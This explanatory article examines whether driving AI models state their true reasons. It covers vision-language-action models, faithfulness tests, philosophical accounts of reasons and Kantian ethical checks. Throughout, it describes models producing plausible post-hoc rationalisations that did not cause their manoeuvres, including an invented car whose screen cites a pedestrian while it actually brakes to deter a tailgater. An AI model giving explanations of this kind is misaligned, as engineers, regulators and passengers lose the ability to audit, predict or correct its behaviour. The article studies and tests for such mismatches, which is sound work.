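# Do self-driving cars report the real reasons for what they do?

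## How does a self-driving car decide, and what does it say about its decisions?

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Some drive only while a person in the driver's seat supervises, while robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In both, a computer uses sensor data to produce a trajectory several times a second. The trajectory is a series of points describing the car's planned path and speed over the next few seconds. Other software turns those points into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

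Many of these systems, or the companies behind them, also explain the driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that outputs the text "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", followed by a trajectory. That sentence is a stated reason, which is the rule or consideration that the system or its maker gives for a manoeuvre. An operative reason is a factor that actually made the difference to the manoeuvre. The two may differ, and the pedestrian in this example may have had nothing to do with the braking.

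### One braking manoeuvre, in a modular system

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb towards a crosswalk 25 metres ahead. The car can stop at the crosswalk by braking fairly gently, at a steady 2 metres per second squared.

The older way to build self-driving software is to split the job into modules. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, associates this design with the cars of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot-car race, and notes that industry adopted it widely because engineers could build and test each module separately. The perception module first turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 1.5 metres to the right of the lane, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction module then extends that motion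 forward and estimates that the pedestrian will be in the lane from about one second to about three and a half seconds from now. At its present speed, the car would reach the same point in two and a half seconds.

The planner then compares candidate trajectories. Some planners apply explicit rules ("if a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, stop before the line"). Others add up costs, in a form like this:

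J(trajectory) = w₁ · collision risk + w₂ · rule-breaking + w₃ · delay + w₄ · discomfort

Engineers set or tune the weights w₁ to w₄, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. In an invented example, holding speed might total 100, nearly all of it from collision risk. A gentle stop might total 6, and an emergency stop 17 because of the jolt. The planner picks the gentle stop, and the control module adjusts the brakes until the car's speed matches the plan.

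An engineer can inspect such a planner by deleting the pedestrian from the object list and rerunning the calculation. Holding speed then carries no penalty, so the car drives on, which shows that the pedestrian changed the decision. But Jiang and colleagues point out that errors in an early module pass uncorrected into later ones. If perception mistakes a blowing plastic bag for a person, the planner's calculation will include a pedestrian who was never there.

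### The same manoeuvre in an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network replaces the chain of modules with one learned function from sensor data to trajectory. Developers typically train it on recorded drives, adjusting its weights until its trajectories resemble the recorded ones. At the crosswalk, the network takes in camera frames and outputs a trajectory whose points get closer together, which means the car slows down. The code contains no pedestrian term that somebody could delete. Jiang and colleagues list opaque reasoning as one of the design's persistent problems because it complicates safety audits.

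Developers accepted this drawback because the modular approach had a problem of its own. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, recalls that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In the same article, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, points out that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, in which error signals flow back through the whole network, and that a network trained this way can still have distinct modules. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a system an engineer can inspect.

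Cameras are seldom the only input. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, shows Waymo's research model EMMA receiving a route command and "historical ego status" along with the images, and Teslarati, a Tesla news site, lists navigation maps and kinematic data among the inputs to Tesla's network. Such a record of the car's own recent positions and speeds, usually called ego history, matters to the question of reasons because a car that has been slowing for the past second will probably keep slowing for the next. When a car brakes for a pedestrian, the network can therefore get much of the braking trajectory right from ego history alone, without using any information about the pedestrian.

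### Models that write before they drive

Driving software first used language for commentary. In the early systems that Jiang and colleagues describe, a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and produces text) narrated the scene while a conventional controller drove the car. The narration was only loosely tied to the controls, and it could include hazards that did not exist.

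A single vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. The text usually comes first. Researchers call it a chain of thought, a term from language models, which often answer better when they write out intermediate steps first. The analogy with driving is imperfect because the answer is a path through space. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that a trash bin and a stalled car are described in very different words but call for the same avoiding manoeuvre. Conversely, "nudge left" and "nudge right" differ by one word but may put the car in different lanes.

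Manalu and colleagues write the process down compactly. The model receives a context x, made up of camera frames, ego history and textual inputs such as driving instructions. It generates reasoning text c from that context, and then a trajectory a:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

In the second expression, the trajectory depends on the text and also directly on the context. If the context already holds everything the network needs to brake, the network may learn in training to make little use of the text, and the car will then slow down whatever the text contains.

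Models also differ in how the text reaches the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with coded movements, so the movements can depend directly on the words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence and pass the state of the language network to a separate "action expert", which refines random noise into a trajectory. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers from the language model instead of the written words. In OmniDrive, the part that plans the trajectory does not take the reasoning as input, so the text cannot have shaped the manoeuvre. Tang and colleagues call the danger in such arrangements post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a plausible account produced alongside or after a decision that it did not shape.

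### Four things that go by the name of "the reason"

When a company, an engineer or a passenger refers to the rule or the reason behind the braking, the word may mean any of these:

| Kind of stated reason | Where it is found | At the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The maker's website or safety documents | "Our cars yield to pedestrians" |
| Planner rule or cost | The driving software | The collision term that made holding speed expensive |
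| Log code or label | The vehicle's records | YIELD_PEDESTRIAN |
| Explanatory sentence | A passenger's screen or an engineer's tool | "Slowing for the pedestrian" |

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that an onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. A published policy like this describes the design that applies to every trip, but it does not explain why a particular car braked on a particular street.

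The rule or cost in the planner comes closest to the real reason for what the car does, because it is part of the calculation. But a rule can be part of the calculation without affecting the result. If a car stops at a crosswalk and there is a stopped van just beyond it, the cost of hitting the van may have been enough to stop the car even without the crosswalk rule.

How well a log label explains a manoeuvre depends largely on when it was attached and by what. A planner can write a code at the moment a rule fires, or another program can classify the finished manoeuvre later from its shape. In the second case, the label describes what the car did, and any reason it implies is a guess. Some labels combine an action with part of its reason. Alpamayo 2 Super, a large open model that NVIDIA offers to developers, predicts "meta-actions" such as yield, change lanes and stop alongside its trajectory.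 "Stop" names only a manoeuvre, but "yield" also gives part of the reason, because a car yields to someone.

The sentence is the easiest of the four to read, but it can be the least connected to what controls the car. According to Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt's summary of a talk by Elluswamy, Tesla's engineers can ask the driving model in plain language why it made a decision, but such auxiliary outputs do not drive the car. This second-hand summary is weak evidence of how the feature works. If it is accurate, the answers are useful for debugging, but engineers still need to check separately whether they are true.

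A display can also show a plan without giving any reason for it. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) describes Tesla's new Reality View, which recreates the street around the car and shows where the software plans to turn or park. Elon Musk says an AI model with a billion parameters generates the picture (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*). A driver who sees an arrow bend towards a roundabout exit learns that the car is about to take that exit, but not why.

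### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on language models distinguishes between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, while a plausible one convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Manalu and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work that includes a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

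Plausibility and faithfulness vary independently. "Slowing for the pedestrian" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian affected the decision. "Slowing because the car was already slowing" would sound like a poor excuse to most passengers, but it could be accurate for a network that relies heavily on ego history. NVIDIA is promising faithfulness when it promotes Alpamayo as a way for engineers to audit "exactly why" an AI made a driving decision. The usual tests do not measure faithfulness. Manalu and colleagues explain that these tests compare the text with reference answers and the trajectory with what a recorded car did next, so a model can score well on both even if its explanation is unrelated to its trajectory.

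Testing faithfulness means changing one thing and seeing whether the trajectory moves, which calls for a measure of movement. The common one is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. For trajectories with H points w₁ … w_H and w′₁ … w′_H,

ADE = (1/H) · Σ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖

If the car at the crosswalk holds its speed, it is 10, 20 and 30 metres along after one, two and three seconds. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it is 9, 16 and 21 metres along. The gaps are 1, 4 and 9 metres, so the ADE, which is their average, is about 4.7 metres. Another measure, final displacement error, uses only the last point and is 9 metres.

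Developers usually use ADE to compare a model's path with a human driver's recorded path, which is why it is called an "error". In the experiments on stated reasons, it usually compares two trajectories from the same model, before and after a change. A large value then means only that the change moved the car's plan, not that the new plan is worse. A small value can also separate opposite decisions. For example, a path that passes half a metre to the left of an obstacle is only one metre from a path that passes half a metre to the right.

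### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest of the robotaxi fleets considered here, with about 4,000 vehicles and plans for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its driverless service is open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that turns the output of both into trajectories. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control by themselves. This design fits neither of the two textbook types. Large "teacher" models train the smaller "student" models that drive the car. A separate validation layer overrules the main system if the proposed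 path is unsafe, so the operative reason for a Waymo car's braking could lie in the decoder or in the validation layer.

Some of Waymo's models produce reasons in words. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides, lists "semantics, rationales & text tokens" among the outputs of the company's foundation model. The slides do not specify whether the cars generate these rationales while driving or whether riders ever see them.

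Tesla switched to an end-to-end design some years ago and sells it to car owners as Full Self-Driving. Its robotaxi service is far smaller than Waymo's. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the service at one million unsupervised miles in September 2026, about 200 million fewer than Waymo. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) counted 34 cars in the whole Houston service area.

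The models that write a reason before every trajectory come mostly from research groups and from NVIDIA's open releases. EMMA was a research prototype, as Understanding AI notes, and Waymo's team listed obstacles to deploying it. Alpamayo is getting closer to use in cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter version that is small enough to run on a car's own computer and turns camera pixels into a trajectory in 160 to 190 milliseconds. Our example car would travel less than two metres in that time. To save computing power, this version writes its reasoning only when needed, so there may be no stated reason to examine on a routine stretch of road. Developers may also distil the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super into a compact model and sell that. A commentator in *NVIDIA Releases Open Reasoning Model for Autonomous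 Vehicles* warns that such compression usually keeps the behaviour but "loses the account of why", and advises buyers to test the version that ships.

Outside researchers test the models they can download. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that driving companies have traditionally kept their model weights closed, and even Alpamayo 1 came with weights and code but without its training data or recipe. Manalu and colleagues ran all four of their models from publicly released checkpoints. Such experiments can show that a driving model's stated reasons may not match the reasons it acts on, and how to look for the mismatch, but they do not by themselves describe any robotaxi fleet. Waymo's cars have different sensors and networks, plus a validation layer that the open models lack, and nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can run the same tests on the software in their cars.

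## What would count as the true reason for a machine's manoeuvre?

To test a stated reason, we need to know what would make it true. Philosophers who study this problem in people usually begin by separating several meanings of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three. A normative reason favours or justifies an act. A motivating reason is one that the person acting takes to favour the act and that guides her in doing it. An explanatory reason explains the act but need not justify it or motivate anyone.

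Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity may justify the tax, but if ministers introduced it because they own shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks, the shares were their motivating reason. Motivating reasons can also differ from explanatory ones, as in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, so nothing justifies the killing. The supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and his belief in it is the explanatory reason.

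If a car mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian and brakes, the mistake explains the braking, but nothing in the street justifies it. The report "slowing for a pedestrian" would match the planner's calculation but misdescribe the street. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can justify an act. In a well-known case, a man receives a glass of petrol that he reasonably takes for gin and tonic. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it, and perspectivists hold that he does. Someone judging the car must likewise choose whether to go by what was in the street or what was in its object list.

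### Many reasons, one cause

A driver slows down outside a school. She has noticed children near the kerb and a speed camera, and either would be a good reason to slow down. If she slowed only because of the camera, then "I slowed for the children" is false, even though she knew they were there and they justified slowing.

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the difference between the two reasons is causal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that he considered giving someone's reason a form of causal explanation, because nothing else accounts for why people have many reasons for an action but act on only one. The driver's real reason is the one that caused her to slow down.

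Causing an action is not quite enough to make something the reason for it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses this as the problem of deviant causal chains. A driver who wants to stop for a pedestrian might be so alarmed by the thought of hitting her that his foot slips onto the brake. His wish to stop would cause the braking, but he would not be braking for that reason. The cause has to work in the right way, and philosophers have found it hard to say what that way is.

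### Can a car act for a reason?

Explanatory reasons are the easiest of the three kinds to find in a car. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of a person who misses a lecture by oversleeping. Oversleeping is a reason why the person missed it, but not a reason for which they missed it. A worn brake pad explains a late stop in the same way.

Cars may have normative reasons too. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound its alarm when there is smoke, although many philosophers assume that only agents can have normative reasons. If Watkins is right, a pedestrian on the crosswalk is a reason for the car to brake, whatever is going on inside the car.

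The dispute is about motivating reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons, and *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) sets out their argument. They hold that whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons. Because an autonomous weapon cannot, deploying one is wrong even if its decisions are as good as a soldier's. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who keeps to all the rules of war but does not care about the suffering he causes, and argue that anyone uneasy about sending him to fight should be equally uneasy about the weapon. The comparison assumes that treating something as a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as the belief that it counts in favour of acting, and that software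 has no such attitudes.

Dombrovszki objects that the argument also applies to self-driving cars, which sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the argument unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* points out that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, and suggests that a weapon's behaviour may directly express the reasons of the people who command it. This suggestion fits a modular car fairly well. Engineers put the collision term in the planner because they did not want the car to hit people, so the reason for braking could be theirs. It fits an end-to-end network less well, because its developers chose the training drives but never wrote down a reason to brake.

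*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) sets a standard for action that a machine could in principle meet: behaviour is action if it has, at least potentially, both a mechanical explanation and an explanation in terms of reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation, since nobody can sensibly suppose that the mosquito thought about it. A hiccup is also mere behaviour, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because it can be explained by the person's reasoning as well as by neurology. The reasons may be poor, but they must be coherent and it must be reasonable to attribute them to the agent, which need not have feelings.

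By this standard, an ordinary neural network does not act. Hooker and Kim say its output is a cause of the robot's behaviour "rather than a reason for it", and conclude that an autonomous robot would also have to generate reasons. They want machines to follow if-then rules in which the if-part captures "the true reason for the action", because they apply their ethical tests to that part.

Vision-language-action models generate reasons, but even a coherent reason can be a post-hoc rationalisation. The driver outside the school could give a coherent account of her concern for the children, and others could reasonably attribute that concern to her. Coherence shows that a reason could explain the behaviour, but Davidson asked which of the possible reasons did. The "true reason" that Hooker and Kim ask for must also have caused the behaviour.

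Philosophers of explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining the outputs of opaque models, disagree about when to use the word "reason". Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that these methods give causal explanations, and that calling them reasons creates false expectations and may lead users to rely on them too much. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be appropriate to explain an AI system's output by the system's own reasons, on the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats acting for reasons as one of several dimensions for comparing systems. Graff's warning seems right for driving models, because passengers may imagine a driver's thoughts behind the models' fluent first-person sentences. Researchers can still find out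 whether the pedestrian affected the braking without settling this dispute.

### A working definition

For a car, then, a causal definition will do: a factor is an operative reason for a manoeuvre if changing that factor, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the manoeuvre. If M(f, r) is the manoeuvre that the system produces from a factor f and the rest of the situation r, then f is operative when

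M(f′, r) ≠ M(f, r)

for some relevant alternative f′. In the crosswalk example, deleting the pedestrian turns a gentle stop into holding speed, so the pedestrian is an operative reason. If changing the colour of her coat leaves the trajectory as it was, the colour is not.

The tester has to choose the alternative scenario. Deleting the pedestrian may give a different result from moving her back onto the kerb, because a cautious planner might slow down a little for someone on the kerb. The tester also has to decide what counts as a different manoeuvre, since a car may brake with or without the pedestrian but brake harder when she is there.

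The definition is broad. Cutting the power to the front camera would change the manoeuvre, but nobody would call the power supply the reason for braking. The definition is therefore most useful for checking a reason that somebody has already proposed, such as an object, a rule, the ego history or a sentence in the chain of thought. It also rightly includes bad reasons. If a network brakes because of a shadow on the road, the shadow is the operative reason, even if it is a poor justification for braking.

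Holding everything else fixed is difficult when the pedestrian has already affected the car's motion. Suppose she caused the car to start slowing a second ago. If a tester deletes her from only the latest camera frame, the record of the car's recent motion still shows it slowing, and the network may keep braking, which would make her look irrelevant. If the tester deletes her from the whole approach, along with the slowing she caused, the car may hold its speed, which would make her look decisive.

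### Active, dormant and distracting objects

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the timing explicitly. It tests driving models on recorded city scenes and sorts the visible objects in each scene by what would happen if they were absent. In one example, a car drives through an intersection on a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a vehicle parked on the right shoulder. The green light is active, since the car proceeds because of it. The pedestrian is dormant because she has no effect now but would have one if she stepped out. The parked vehicle is a distractor, with no plausible influence on the car's behaviour.

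| Status | Definition |
|---|---|
| Active | Removing the object throughout the past two seconds would change the car's present speed, acceleration or heading change |
| Dormant | The object is not active, but one physically realistic move of its own within half a second could make it so |
| Distractor | The object is visible but neither active nor dormant |

Chembu and colleagues then divide active objects by when they have their effect. A sustaining object is one whose removal now would also change the car's behaviour, such as a vehicle the car is following. A triggering object has already had its effect, such as a green light the car has just passed. The pedestrian in the ego-history example is a triggering object if the car would keep braking without her.

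The benchmark limits the dormant category to road users that show some intent to move towards the car's path, so that it doesn't include every pedestrian and parked car. A pedestrian at the kerb who faces the road and is moving forward qualifies, but one who stands still and faces away does not, nor does a parked car whose door might open. The category also depends on the car's route. A vehicle on the left may be dormant when the instruction is to go straight and active when it is to change lanes to the left.

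Dormant objects, which are present but not affecting the manoeuvre, make especially convincing false reasons. A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" and sees a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will probably believe the explanation, even if the car is slowing only because the vehicle in front is.

The labels are careful judgements about what influenced the human driver in the recorded scene, since nobody could go back and remove objects from the street to check. An AI model proposed the labels and people reviewed them, correcting 46% of the scenes, usually by changing an object's causal status. A parked van that was a distractor for the human driver may still be an operative reason for a network that has learned to slow down near vans. To find out, a tester has to remove the van from the network's input.

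### Reasoning that carries the decision

The same causal test applies to a model's written reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. Writing out its reasoning could improve a model's driving even if the model chose its trajectory on other grounds. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line dashed, then changes lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should continue straight when the tree is gone.

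Their formal definition treats the reasoning text c as a series of steps: a description of the scene (c₁), a justification (c₂) and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right" (c₃). In the strictest case, each step depends only on the one before it:

p(a, c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | c₁) · p(c₃ | c₂) · p(a | c₃)

As before, x is the context and a is the trajectory. This time the context appears only in the first term, so it can affect the trajectory only through the text. Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if every route from observation to action passes through the written steps. If somebody replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and leaves the images unchanged, a faithful model must plan a right turn, and the images must have no other route by which they could restore the original plan.

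Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a practical car. The word "yield" contains no distances, so a planner that received only that word could not tell whether to stop in 10 metres or 25. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. A more workable standard would let the images supply the distances and require the text to determine which manoeuvre the car makes.

Checking mechanistic faithfulness means intervening on the text again and again, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a direct training target. They therefore define a weaker property, behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the model's ordinary output. It consists of five comparisons:

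- the description with the scene
- the justification with the description
- the decision with the justification
- the trajectory with the decision
- the trajectory with the justification

A trace, meaning one complete piece of written reasoning, passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. If a model is mechanistically faithful and the checker makes no mistakes, every trace will pass the consistency check. A car that writes "turn right" and then drives straight on is therefore not mechanistically faithful.

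A model's explanations can be consistent with its driving without being the true reasons for it, as two imaginary models show. Both drive past the same hundred crosswalks, fifty of which have a pedestrian on them. Model A uses the camera images only to write its text, and plans its trajectory from the text. Model B uses the images to write its text and, separately, to plan its trajectory. Both write "pedestrian ahead, slowing down" and brake at the fifty occupied crosswalks and nowhere else, so their records are identical and perfectly consistent. If a tester then overwrites the text at one occupied crosswalk with "the road is clear, keeping speed", Model A drives on, but Model B still brakes because it doesn't plan from the text. The test shows that Model B's explanations were post-hoc rationalisations, which another thousand recorded drives would not have revealed.

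The proof of necessity also assumes that words keep their usual meanings. A model could write "keeping speed" at every occupied crosswalk and brake whenever it had written "keeping speed". The text would fully control the braking and still be false. This case resembles that of the driver whose foot slipped. A test of written reasoning therefore has to check that the trajectory changes in the direction the new words imply. Any other change would show only that the text has some influence.

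### When two causes are each enough

Removing one factor at a time can fail to identify the reason for a manoeuvre when either of two factors would have produced it alone. For example, a planner might calculate the deceleration each object requires and apply the larger figure. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second. A pedestrian requires 3.0 m/s² and a braking car ahead requires 3.5 m/s², so the planner chooses 3.5. The table shows what happens when each object is removed, with average displacement error (ADE) measured against the original plan at one, two and three seconds.

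| Removed | Deceleration | Does the car brake? | ADE from original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 m/s² | Yes | 0 m |
| Pedestrian | 3.5 m/s² | Yes | 0 m |
| Car ahead | 3.0 m/s² | Yes | 1.2 m |
| Both | 0 m/s² | No | 8.2 m |

If the tester records only whether the car brakes, removing either object alone makes no difference. The simple test therefore identifies neither object as a reason, and the car appears to be braking for no reason. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

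Testing sets of causes solves this problem. Removing both objects ends the braking, and putting either one back restores it, so each is sufficient on its own. The car brakes because at least one of them is there. Chembu and colleagues build a similar check into their questions. They ask whether a car would drive differently if the light turned green, and the answer depends on whether a vehicle in front is holding it back anyway.

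Measuring how much each object affects the braking distinguishes the two. Removing the pedestrian doesn't change the trajectory, while removing the car ahead reduces the deceleration by 0.5 m/s², so the car ahead determined how hard the self-driving car braked. CausalDriveBench counts a change in speed as an effect, so by its definitions the car ahead is active and the pedestrian is at most dormant, even though she would have made the self-driving car brake if the car ahead had not been there.

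A tester who wants a single number for each object can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the objects in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If the pedestrian comes first, she contributes 3.0 and the car ahead adds 0.5. If the car ahead comes first, it contributes 3.5 and the pedestrian adds nothing. The averages are 1.5 for the pedestrian and 2.0 for the car ahead, which add up to the 3.5 that the planner applied. These shares are easy to misread, because the pedestrian's 1.5 comes entirely from the order in which she is added before the car ahead, even though that car was present in the actual scene.

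Whether "slowing for the pedestrian" is a faithful explanation here depends on the question. An answer to why the car braked at all should mention both objects, while an answer to why it braked at 3.5 m/s² should mention the car ahead. A complete answer would be "braking for the car ahead, and would have braked slightly less hard for the pedestrian alone".

Testing every set of objects soon becomes impractical, because ten objects make 1,024 combinations. A tester with limited time can first remove only the object named in the stated reason, then remove it together with the other objects most likely to have caused the manoeuvre.

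## Why does a wrong reason spoil the ethical judgement?

Some ethical tests look only at an action's consequences. Others, in a tradition that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, look at the rule behind the action, and the rule includes the reasons for acting. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, work out tests of the Kantian sort for machines. They write a decision as an "action plan", meaning a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, do this":

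C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here a is the agent, C(a) the conditions and A(a) the action. The arrow means that the agent regards the conditions as justifying the action. "Brake at 2 metres per second squared" states an action but no conditions, so there is no rule to test.

### The generalisation test

The best known of these tests is the generalisation principle. An agent must be able to believe, without being irrational, that its reasons would still hold if everyone to whom they apply acted the same way. A plan passes if

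◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The part in brackets describes a world in which everyone adopts the plan, the agent's own conditions still hold, and the agent still acts. P means that such a world is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe this.

Kim and colleagues start with a shoplifter who takes a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in his position did the same, the shop would bring in security measures and he could no longer get away with it. His plan fails because it depends on a condition that would disappear if everyone followed it.

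Their first driving example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they will get it to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. Whether drivers would react this way is a factual question that Kim and colleagues leave to observation. If they would, the rule fails. A rule that added "and there is a medical emergency" should pass, even though the siren sounds the same under either rule, because drivers already make way for medical emergencies.

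For an automated vehicle, Kim and colleagues treat the designer of the software as the agent, so their test can be applied without settling whether a car has reasons of its own. The test assumes that somebody wrote the rule, and they accept that the part of the system that makes ethically relevant decisions must therefore consist of explicit rules. For a purely learned system, they suggest deriving rules that approximate what the network does and perhaps testing those. But a derived rule is itself another stated reason, so the verdict is only as reliable as the approximation.

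### An excuse that passes the test

A wrong reason can make an action pass an ethical test it would otherwise fail. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine an ambulance driver stuck in heavy traffic on his way to an appointment with his boss. He turns on the siren although there is no emergency. He says he did so because he was late for his boss, the traffic was heavy and he could get away with it. This combination is so rare that hardly anything would change if every ambulance driver acted on it. He would still get away with it, so the rule passes the test.

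Hooker and Kim doubt that this is his real rule. Suppose that on another day he is late to collect his children from day care because the engine would not start. If he would use the siren then too, the boss and the traffic were incidental, and the rule he follows is to use the siren whenever being on time really matters, the siren will get him there on time and he can get away with it. That rule fails because the city would crack down if all ambulance drivers followed it.

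The test requires an action plan to be as general as possible while still accurately describing the agent's reasoning. Otherwise anyone could get a bad plan through the test by adding details until the plan hardly ever applied.

Hooker and Kim find the real rule by changing the situation and considering whether the driver would still do the same thing. The same check identifies an operative reason in a car. They require every condition in a plan to be necessary, so a condition whose absence would change nothing does not belong in the plan. This requirement applies even though they describe the conditions as considerations the agent takes as sufficient, as opposed to psychological causes.

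The problem also arises with braking. In an invented case, a car drives along a street with a van close behind and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The car brakes briefly, and its screen shows "slowing for the pedestrian".

| | Stated rule | Operative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A pedestrian may step out | Flashing the brake lights will make the driver behind drop back |
| Action | Brake briefly | Brake briefly |
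| If every car did this | Pedestrians would still step out, and slowing would still protect them | Drivers would learn that brake lights often mean nothing, and would stop dropping back |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails |

The car moves the same way in both columns. If an assessor believes the reason on the screen, they approve a rule the car does not follow and never examine the rule it does follow. In another case, the rule the car follows might also be acceptable, but the assessor would be right only by luck.

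Kim and colleagues' two further tests also depend on the conditions. One is respect for autonomy, which forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and a bystander pulls her back from the kerb. If his rule is "when a car is coming and someone is about to cross, stop them", it can never conflict with her plan, because she does not plan to cross in front of cars. If his rule is "when someone is about to cross, stop them", it conflicts with her plan, even if a car was coming this time.

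The other test, utility, requires the action to do at least as much expected good, in those conditions, as any ethical alternative. Kim and colleagues describe a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another driver follows closely behind. They conclude that the car should brake hard, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas the driver behind may still avoid a collision. If a shadow had triggered the braking, the same emergency stop would fail the utility test, because it would put the driver behind in the same danger without protecting anyone in front.

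### Prediction, equal treatment and blame

A false reason also does damage unrelated to Kant, because people use a system's reasons to predict what it will do in new situations. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) recalls an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in snow "wolf". If it had come with the explanation "wolf, because of the muzzle", its users would have expected it to get that husky right. Similarly, if a car reports braking for people but actually brakes for crosswalk stripes, its report will seem accurate until somebody crosses where there are no stripes.

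False reasons can also hide unequal treatment. Kim and colleagues cite research on "ordinary prejudice", in which unconscious associations about race or gender lead people to discriminate unintentionally. They warn that systems trained on human behaviour can pick this up. A network trained on recorded drives might learn to yield later in some neighbourhoods because the recorded drivers did. If its stated rule is "yield to pedestrians", checking that rule for bias would find none, because the rule doesn't include the neighbourhood.

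A wrong reason can put the blame on the wrong people. Suppose a car brakes late for a cyclist and its log records late detection as the reason, so the company retrains its perception system. If the car detected the cyclist in time but braked late because the planner put too little weight on collision risk, the perception team takes the blame for someone else's decision. The fault also remains in every car that runs the same planner.

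Someone who judges by outcomes may consider a fleet better than human drivers if it injures fewer people per million miles, whatever reasons its screens display. This position is strong because harm rates capture the effects of every cause, including causes that no explanation mentions. For deciding whether a fleet should be on the road at all, a large, honestly kept record of injuries is better evidence than any number of explanations.

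But a harm rate is measured on particular roads with particular software. Applying it to a new city or software version assumes that the cars will keep responding to the same things. Averages can also hide who gets hurt. A hypothetical fleet might injure 9 of the 900,000 walking pedestrians it meets and 11 of the 100,000 wheelchair users, for a total of 20 injuries in a million encounters. If human drivers would have injured 30, at the same rate for both groups, the fleet causes a third fewer injuries overall but injures wheelchair users almost four times as often as human drivers would.

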